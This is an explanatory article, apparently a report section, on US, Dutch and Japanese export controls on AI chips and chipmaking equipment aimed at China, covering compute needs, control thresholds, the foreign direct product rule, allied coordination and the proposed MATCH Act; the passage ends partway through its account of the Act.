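# Allied restrictions on advanced chips and the AI rivalry with China

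## AI chips, the countries that make them, and the controls since 2019

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips that only a few countries can make. Since 2019 the United States and some of its allies have restricted which of these chips, and which of the machines for making them, Chinese buyers can obtain. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce office that writes and enforces export rules, does most of this work. The Netherlands and Japan, whose firms build much of the world's chipmaking equipment, have their own rules. Advanced chips also depend on what South Korea, Taiwan and Germany supply.

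The policy is based on the claim that whoever has the most computing power has a large advantage in building the most capable AI systems.

### Why frontier AI takes so many chips

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer runs text through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process over trillions of words. Each word requires several operations per parameter. The capacity to do this work, and to run the finished model for users, is called compute.

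Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^26 operations, a plausible size for a recent frontier model, would take one H100 about 3,000 years at full speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish it in about a month, with each chip working at 40% of its peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

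Real clusters have grown accordingly. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000. It also cites a cluster of roughly 100,000 GPUs that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, and expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030. The 2030 estimates assume that developers will keep finding it worthwhile to scale up, which is uncertain.

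Because chips differ in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak processing rate divided by that of one H100, so a chip with a quarter of the H100's rate counts as 0.25 H100e. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses the unit to count smuggled chips, among other things. This rough measure leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two clusters with the same H100e total may train a model at quite different speeds.

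### From design software to the data centre

Nvidia designs its processors in California and owns no chip factories. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to simulate circuits and translate them into manufacturing instructions. US firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, together with Siemens of Germany, dominate the market for this software.

The design then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. For the most advanced processors, this is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry treats wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon, with very pure chemicals. Japan leads in these materials, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, a foreign-policy institute.

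The next step is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on the silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly. Its older machines use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV). Its newer ones use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. No other company sells an EUV machine because the technology is so difficult. A laser strikes droplets of tin to produce the light, mirrors from the German firm Zeiss guide it through a vacuum, and less than 1% of the source's energy reaches the wafer. Early machines cost more than $100 million, and according to CSIS, Intel and others doubted they would ever pay for themselves.

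A foundry without EUV can still make some advanced chips by multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn with a DUV machine. SMIC, China's largest foundry, reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which surprised many experts. The extra steps lower the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. As a hypothetical example, if each extra step ruined one chip in a hundred, forty extra steps would ruin about a third of the output.

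Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. The leading makers of these machines are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

The finished processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The amount of HBM determines how many of a model's parameters the processor can keep nearby before engineers have to split the model across several chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most HBM, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. Advanced packaging, most of which TSMC also does, then joins the processor and memory on a common base. The Elcano Royal Institute lists China itself among the main locations for ordinary packaging and testing, along with Malaysia, Vietnam and others, so other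 countries have little to withhold from China at this stage.

Manufacturers mount the packaged chips in servers, and operators install the servers in data centres by the tens of thousands. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The supply chain begins and ends with American firms, but much of its middle lies in Asia and the Netherlands, so Washington cannot run the controls alone. The Secretary of Commerce acknowledged this dependence in a finding on semiconductor imports published in the Federal Register (2026), concluding that domestic capacity in chips, advanced lithography and etching tools falls short of domestic demand.

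### What makes a step a point of control

The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Most of them would give a government little leverage. A step provides leverage only if few firms can supply it, a buyer who loses access needs years to find or build a substitute, and every government with a capable supplier restricts access at the same time.

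EUV meets the first condition better than anything else in the supply chain because it has one supplier and one government to persuade. More firms in more countries make DUV, etching and deposition tools, so more governments have to agree.

How quickly China can replace foreign technology is harder to judge from outside. CSIS compares chip design software with the operating system that Huawei, the Chinese designer of the Ascend AI chips, wrote after US restrictions in 2019 cut it off from Google's version of Android. Huawei could build its operating system on open-source code, but design software has no such base. The company would have to write the layout and simulation programs almost from scratch and incorporate decades of manufacturing know-how. As a reason for caution, CSIS also notes that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because they thought optical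 lithography was near its limit, but optical lithography continued to advance. Steps that look irreplaceable today may also turn out to have workarounds, and multi-patterning is already a partial one.

The third condition, which is political, fails most easily. If American toolmakers stop selling and a foreign competitor takes over their orders (called backfill), the United States loses revenue while China loses very little. A milder version of the problem persisted into 2026. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that US rules bar KLA, Lam and Applied Materials from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may still do so. Washington can try to persuade its allies, or it can use the foreign direct product rule, which claims US authority over goods made abroad with US technology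 or equipment.

China holds some points of control itself, notably the refining of rare earths.

### Chronology

- **2019.** Under US pressure, the Dutch government holds back the licence that ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China.
- **7 October 2022.** The US restricts both the purchase and the manufacture of high-end chips by China. The rules, which BIS summarised in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), cover AI chips, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and the work of US persons in certain Chinese factories.
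- **July and September 2023.** Japanese and then Dutch controls on advanced chipmaking equipment take effect.
- **17 October 2023.** BIS extends its rules to less powerful chips, more machines and more countries. The legal commentary in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reads the equipment changes as an apparent attempt to reach parity with the Dutch and the Japanese.
- **2 December 2024.** BIS adds HBM, 24 types of equipment and three types of software, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List, for which exporters need a licence. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes the package.
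- **January and May 2025.** The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it, though, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes, the earlier controls on China stay.
- **April 2025 to January 2026.** The US blocks sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced performance made for that market, and reverses itself in July. In December it agrees to sales of the stronger H200. A rule of 15 January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.
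- **11 December 2025.** The US launches Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on AI and chip supply chains. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands belong to it; Taiwan has guest status.
- **19 November 2026.** A US rule takes effect against remote access, the renting of chips in foreign data centres over the internet. The text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules said "artificial intelligence", as an executive order now requires.
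- **3 December 2026.** The last lawmaker whose consent was needed lets three measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. As Bloomberg's Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips a generation beyond the H200 for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia had by then stopped selling H200s to China.

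Through 2024 the controls mostly expanded from chips to the machines that make them and the memory they use. Since then the direction of policy has been much less steady. The administration loosened the rules on chip sales and later tightened those on rented compute. Congress, which had largely left the subject to the executive, is now trying to write parts of the policy into law.

### The stated aims

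US officials have given several reasons for these controls, and a measure that succeeds by one of them can fail by another.

The military reason for the controls appears most consistently. In 2022 BIS said that China uses advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning, run autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. The controls succeed on this count if they deny the Chinese armed forces and security services something they would otherwise have. That is hard to achieve, because a weapons laboratory can probably do a great deal with a few thousand chips, and that many are easy to miss in a trade of millions.

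A separate aim of the controls is leadership in AI. Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's national security adviser dropped the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, records that BIS cited these words when it briefed the public on the rules. By this standard, success depends on the gap between the best American and the best Chinese systems, and a few thousand diverted chips hardly matter. CSIS argues that national totals of compute are a misleading measure of that gap, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. The value of a lead is also open to question because, as the Elcano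 Royal Institute observes, making chips cheaply and quickly will matter more than having the best ones if models become good enough for most uses and progress slows.

In December 2024 BIS said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's domestic chip industry. These aims can conflict, because a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and its money helps Huawei improve. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory are an attempt to achieve both aims by limiting what Huawei can make with the extra money.

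In January 2026, BIS justified its looser policy on the H200 by the benefits of US leadership in AI, the same aim that had justified the tighter policy. Several of the new policy's conditions fit that aim, since exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. Elcano Royal Institute describes the logic as a "moving gap", in which China may buy chips the United States has already surpassed and the revenue funds the next generation. The institute also expects the first H200s that reach China to go to military uses, because Chinese users could not entrust sensitive work to data centres abroad. If that is right, the decision could serve US leadership in AI while defeating the military purpose of the controls.

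Concern about the dangers of AI itself came later. In 2024 BIS warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The AI Diffusion Rule (Federal Register, 2025) discusses the risks and benefits of advanced models, including that they let laypeople use scientific tools that once required specialised skills. The rule of November 2026 cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These concerns are all about misuse, mostly by an adversary. The broader idea that control over chips could help governments restrain dangerous AI development anywhere appears mainly in proposals for international agreements.

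Keeping China behind in AI preserves leadership but does not by itself reduce risk. A control that keeps China two years behind reduces misuse only if the people who would misuse dangerous capabilities cannot get them another way, such as through stolen or freely published models. It makes AI development safer only if the leading country uses some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

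## How the rules define a restricted chip or machine

An exporter has to be able to tell whether a control applies to a particular product and buyer. The United States uses the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled product a classification number. AI processors have the number 3A090. Computers and circuit boards that contain them have the number 4A090, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) explains, so a buyer cannot avoid the control by ordering complete servers. A processor that falls outside the definition in 3A090 can usually go to China without a licence.

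### Processing power and density

BIS rates a processor by its total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, counts twice because it combines a multiplication and an addition.

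Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the result is the same.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. Only logic dies made with newer, three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, flat transistors.

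BIS set the present thresholds in October 2023. Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives them as follows.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100's score is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Processors not designed or marketed for data centres fall under 3A090 only if they reach 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, did reach it, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D.

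The rules include density figures because a limit on TPP alone is easy to avoid. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes the workaround BIS had in mind, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips with the same combined power. If Nvidia split the H100 design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4, and all four would fall under 3A090.a.

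### Chips built to fit under a threshold

The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had both a high processing rate and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept the H100's processing rate, cut the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the H800. It did the same with the older A100. A year after the original rule, BIS dropped connection speed from the definition and added performance density.

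Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Under the 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more stays outside 3A090 only if its density is below 1.6, which would take a die of more than 1,500 mm². Lithography machines can print only about 860 mm² at a time, so the practical ceiling for a single-die chip is a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the limit. Nvidia used the H100's full-sized die, which brings the density down to 2.9. At the same TPP, a die smaller than 740 mm² would have been too dense.

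The density limit made Nvidia use as much silicon in an H20 as in an H100 for about 15% of the processing rate. But neither TPP nor density measures memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM and can read 4 terabytes from it each second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes for the H100. When a model generates text, the processor spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so an H20 can sometimes serve users as quickly as an H100, although it is a poor chip for training. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a company about a specific product, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

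Regulators can also set a threshold to fit existing chips. In January 2026, BIS introduced a case-by-case policy on sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. National Law Review lists the MI325X's TPP as 20,919, which is 0.4% below the limit, and the TPP of Nvidia's newer B200 as 36,000. BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which should stop manufacturers from designing new chips to fit it.

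These controls do not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their performance density. Ten chips just under that limit have roughly the same total TPP as one H100, but they are less useful for training because spreading a run over ten times as many chips greatly increases the communication between them.

### The buyer and the licence policy

The restrictions on a chip that falls under 3A090 depend on its destination and buyer. The strictest apply to Macau and Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Two other groups, D:1 and D:4, include Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States.

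A Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Since 2023 the rules have treated a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Singapore branch of a Beijing company needs a licence just as the parent would.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out how BIS then reviews licence applications. BIS applies a presumption of denial to D:5 countries and Macau, meaning it will normally refuse, but it decides case by case on the lower-performance chips for China and Macau. It applies a presumption of approval to D:1 and D:4 countries. Applications for the five new countries get case-by-case review, according to National Law Review (2026).

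Under the January 2026 rule, BIS could approve H200s case by case for a company in Shanghai but would by default refuse the same chips for that company's data centre in Malaysia. A&O Shearman's summary describes case-by-case review as applying to Chinese-owned companies generally, so either BIS has dropped the distinction or the summary omits it.

The headquarters test is only as reliable as the information about ownership. A front company with no formal tie to China can pass it and buy on a Chinese customer's behalf. BIS maintains that such purchases have always required a licence, because the rule covers exports "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS now invites companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report their own violations. BIS's reading also covers some rented computing power.

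### Memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 3A090.c, in December 2024. It covers memory stacks whose bandwidth divided by area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, moves about 819 gigabytes per second over roughly 110 to 120 mm², or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The figure for the much older HBM2 is nearly 3. The threshold in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) was low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production.

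The entry applies to HBM sold as a separate product. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, the processor's TPP and density determine whether the whole package needs a licence. For a few months, Nvidia could therefore deliver HBM to China inside an H20, while Samsung could not sell the memory there separately.

Other companies used the same gap more crudely. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that several Taiwanese firms loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that the product appeared to comply but buyers in China could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judges from the firms' revenues that this trade has stopped.

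The timing of the controls was probably a bigger weakness than their wording. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million Samsung stacks in the month before the controls took effect, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million processors.

### Chipmaking machines and their parts

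Entry 3B001 lists chipmaking machines by type, with separate technical limits for etching, deposition, lithography and other equipment, because no single score works for machines that do such different jobs.

All EUV machines need a licence. For DUV machines, BIS first estimates the finest feature a machine can print by multiplying the wavelength of its light by 0.25 and dividing by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The limit is 45 nanometres. An immersion machine, which holds a film of water between lens and wafer, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of 1.35, so the result is about 36 nanometres and the machine may be restricted. A dry machine with the same wavelength and an aperture of 0.93 comes out at about 52 nanometres and is not restricted.

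The other criterion is overlay, the error with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. Multi-patterning requires low overlay because each extra exposure has to line up with the last. The Bureau of Industry and Security first focused on machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres for some shipments, which extended the controls to older immersion machines that Chinese foundries could use to make advanced chips.

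Technical limits leave many ordinary machines and supplies uncontrolled, so BIS also restricts goods based on the factory that will use them. A supplier needs a licence for almost any item under US jurisdiction if it knows the item will help make "advanced-node" chips in China. The term covers logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and the denser kinds of DRAM. A related rule covers parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines, but only parts on the Commerce Control List, so an unlisted generic pump or valve can still go to a Chinese toolmaker.

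The factory test depends on what happens inside a particular building, which a foreign supplier can rarely inspect. A chipmaker might order machines for an old production line, then send the wafers next door for the difficult steps. In its slides, the Bureau of Industry and Security addresses this by treating two connected buildings as one facility unless the supplier obtains an official opinion that they are separate.

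New techniques also create gaps in the rules. Grunewald and Akula point out that the December 2024 controls omit equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins memory layers directly and will probably be important for future generations of HBM.

### How US law applies to goods made abroad

The United States claims authority over many foreign-made goods, such as AI chips from Taiwan and etching machines from South Korea, even if they never enter the country. It bases this claim on what the goods contain or how they were made.

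The older approach is a minimum US-content test, known as the de minimis rule. An exporter adds up the value of the US parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination. If those parts make up more than 25% of the product's value, the product falls under US rules for a sale to China. The threshold is 10% for Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. A hypothetical $20 million etching machine would need a licence for China if it contained $6 million of controlled US parts, but not if it contained $3 million. The test does not cover products whose US parts are essential but cheap, and it gives foreign manufacturers a reason to replace US parts. BIS has removed the minimum for certain machines, including some lithography tools, so even a small amount of US content now counts.

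The foreign direct product rule depends on whether the maker used US software, US technology or a factory whose main equipment came from US technology. TSMC uses American design software and machines, so the rule covers the AI processors it makes in Taiwan. According to National Law Review, these processors remain under US jurisdiction when another company builds them into a foreign server.

In December 2024 BIS broadened the rule for chipmaking machines, so that containing a chip made with US technology is now enough for a machine to be covered. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* reports that BIS also tells exporters to presume that every chipmaking machine contains such a chip, so in practice the rule covers virtually all of them.

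The hypothetical Korean machine with $3 million of US parts would thus pass the 25% test but still need a licence because of a chip on its control board. The licence requirement covers all of China for a specified group of advanced tools, but for most others it applies only when the goods are for factories marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, BIS gave 16 organisations that mark when it introduced the rule.

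This is a very wide claim of jurisdiction, but BIS's actual control is narrower. BIS exempted machines from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls, which excludes the most important foreign toolmakers. BIS also has little power over Chinese manufacturers selling to Chinese factories. Other companies comply mainly because they fear losing access to American customers and suppliers.

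The Entity List restricts named buyers rather than particular products. A listing can extend US authority to foreign goods destined for that buyer, and the footnotes specify how far. In October 2023, for instance, BIS added 13 Chinese chip designers and subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that their Footnote 4 designation requires foreign foundries to get a licence before sending these companies their chips.

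A list of named companies goes out of date as soon as one of them sets up a new company. BIS wrote a rule to cover any subsidiary majority-owned by listed companies, but suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of trade talks with China. The list also lacks some obvious candidates. Grunewald and Akula found that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, was still not on it as of February 2026.

### Chips that a foundry makes for someone else

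A foundry receives a layout with billions of transistors and has no easy way to tell how fast the finished product will run or who will use it. In 2024, analysts found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend processor, although Huawei had been on the Entity List for five years. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that BIS cited foundries' difficulty in judging their customers' chips as a reason for new rules in January 2025.

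Those rules reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or below is a data-centre processor under 3A090.a, unless it has specified evidence to the contrary. A trusted designer can supply that evidence by certifying the chip's performance. Otherwise, the company that packages the chip, either the foundry itself or an approved packaging company, can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

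Transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP, but a foundry can estimate it from the die area and the manufacturing process. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a leading phone processor has about 20 billion, so the limit separates the two fairly well. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* also describes higher limits of 35 and 40 billion, which apply in later years to chips without HBM.

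Like the earlier thresholds, this one gave companies a reason to design chips that fall below it. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes the scheme that Washington wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a design company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI processor into chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

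The November 2026 rule therefore closes both transistor-count routes to any designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly controlled countries. These designers must have approved or authorised status instead.

"Approved" chip designers have applied to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and passed its review. "Authorised" designers have a provisional status, open to companies from Taiwan and certain US partner countries (Country Groups A:1 and A:5) that accept extra reporting. BIS planned to tighten the provisional status in April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer can keep the status for only 180 days after it applies for approval.

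Under the November rule, a foundry or packaging company also needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight singles out Israel, whose designers cannot qualify as authorised and so face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

The effect on ordinary electronics could be considerable. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put several shipments for Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked their compliance, although TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The 16/14-nanometre presumption dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents it as new. The new difficulty is that a Chinese designer of phone or car processors can no longer overcome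 the presumption by showing a low transistor count.

Designers elsewhere still have that option. A company in Japan that hides its Chinese owner could use it, or claim authorised status, until BIS or the foundry discovered the owner.

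## How Washington gets other supplier countries to apply the same controls

After the United States' own chipmaking machines, the most important are Dutch and Japanese. Washington has pressed both governments to restrict these machines under their own laws, and has mostly held back from applying the foreign direct product rule to them. Both governments have adopted some of the restrictions Washington wants, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to setting a deadline for the rest.

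### Backfill

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get a good substitute from another country. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker plans to buy 100 etching machines from an American company for $5 million each, and Washington forbids the sale. If a Japanese competitor can deliver 90 similar machines at the same price, the chipmaker is only ten machines short, while the American company loses $500 million in sales and the Japanese company gains $450 million. The Japanese company will spend part of that on research, so it may later take customers from its American rival in unrestricted markets.

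Every supplier country therefore has a reason to let the others restrict sales first. If its firms can supply what allied firms stop selling, they gain orders for as long as its allies restrict sales and it does not. It also has little reason to stop its own firms from selling if it expects its allies to continue.

Backfill is seldom complete or immediate, because a factory tunes its process to particular machines and may need months to switch to another make. A chip factory also needs every type of machine, so it cannot expand if all the suppliers of one hard-to-replace type withhold it. Immersion DUV lithography machines come from two companies, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan, so withholding them depends on two governments.

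It is hard to say how much backfill has happened. Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter, cites an investigation by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. The investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. These figures show how much equipment China could still buy after the controls began, but they are weak evidence of backfill because the five include American firms and ASML has no American rival in lithography whose orders it could take over.

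### From a veto to voluntary lists

During the Cold War, Western governments dealt with the same problem through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris. Its members, 17 by the end, kept common lists of goods that they would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. A member generally needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a listed item, so the United States could veto a French or Japanese sale.

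Although members could veto exports, CoCom relied on national officials to catch false paperwork. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment suited to making quieter submarine propellers. After the sales became public in 1987, Congress imposed trade sanctions on the companies.

CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members. Like CoCom's members, they agree on lists of goods and technologies to control, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and no member can veto another's decision. Adding an item to the lists takes consensus, and Russia is a member, so new controls aimed at China's chip industry have little chance of being adopted.

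A revived CoCom would also be harder to hold together than the original, whose members traded fairly little with the Soviet bloc. China, by contrast, will account for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The United States has therefore bargained with one or two governments at a time.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came in

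In 2019 ASML was preparing to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American technology for the United States to block the sale under the 25% content test. Amuse on X recounts that Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse. ASML lost its Chinese EUV business but could still sell DUV machines there.

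Washington asked more of its allies with the controls of October 2022. It restricted American toolmakers first and then tried to persuade the allies to follow, which ChinaTalk describes as giving them a grace period. In January 2023 officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington. They did not publish its terms, and each ally wrote its own rules. Japan required licences for 23 kinds of equipment from July, and the Netherlands required them from September for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, as well as some deposition tools.

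Washington obtained controls on machines that American companies do not make. In return, it accepted rules that took effect later and were narrower than its own. The Dutch company ASML could ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan stopped its companies from servicing machines already in China. Japan also avoided singling out China. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that the Japanese rules formally apply to exports to every destination, and that the three countries' equipment lists still differ.

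The understanding did not settle what to do about older immersion machines. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two of them, ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, on the ground that they contained some American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian article based on Reuters reporting, says that Dutch members of parliament asked their government what the step meant for national sovereignty, while ASML struggled to get licences from two governments.

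In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing and adopted the American wording on lithography. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for Dutch security. The Netherlands accepted a control it had not chosen but regained the right to decide on each sale, and ASML had one licensing office to deal with. Amuse on X cites the episode as proof that patient pressure works without a new law. The episode supports the opposite view just as well, because the Dutch changed their rules only after the United States had restricted the machines.

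When BIS broadened the foreign direct product rule three months later, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had comparable controls. The exemption was valuable to ASML and Tokyo Electron because it let them make many sales without a second licensing process in Washington. It also gave the United States leverage, because BIS can withdraw it. Withdrawal is one of the methods Congress later proposed.

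South Korea and Taiwan did not receive the exemption. They also differ from the countries that did in that their largest chip companies buy far more chipmaking equipment than either country sells. Washington mainly wants them to control memory and finished processors, and the foreign direct product rule already covers much of that. In June 2025 Taiwan added its own control by putting Huawei and SMIC on a list of organisations to which Taiwanese companies need a licence to export.

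South Korea is particularly vulnerable because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China and need American tools to keep them up to date. In 2023 BIS gave both companies standing permission to import such tools, but at the end of 2025 it replaced that permission with annual approvals.

### The MATCH Act, step by step

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would replace this loose bargaining with a procedure that has set dates. Its two main texts are the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version put to a House committee.

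The Commerce and State Departments must first list the equipment and components that China cannot make in sufficient volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The Senate text defines sufficient volume as 75% of current demand in China and the other countries of concern. It treats quality as comparable if a chipmaker elsewhere would be just as willing to use the Chinese machine. Whatever the departments decide, the Senate list must include all immersion DUV machines and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory such as HBM. No listed machine could go to any buyer in China, apart from the foreign-owned plants described below.

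The original bill also named cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, an amendment has since removed the blanket ban on them.

A separate list covers plants, which would lose access to far more than the listed machines. The list includes Chinese-owned factories that make advanced-node chips and, in the Senate text, every facility belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Tom's Hardware points out that the restrictions would automatically apply to any new subsidiaries of these firms.

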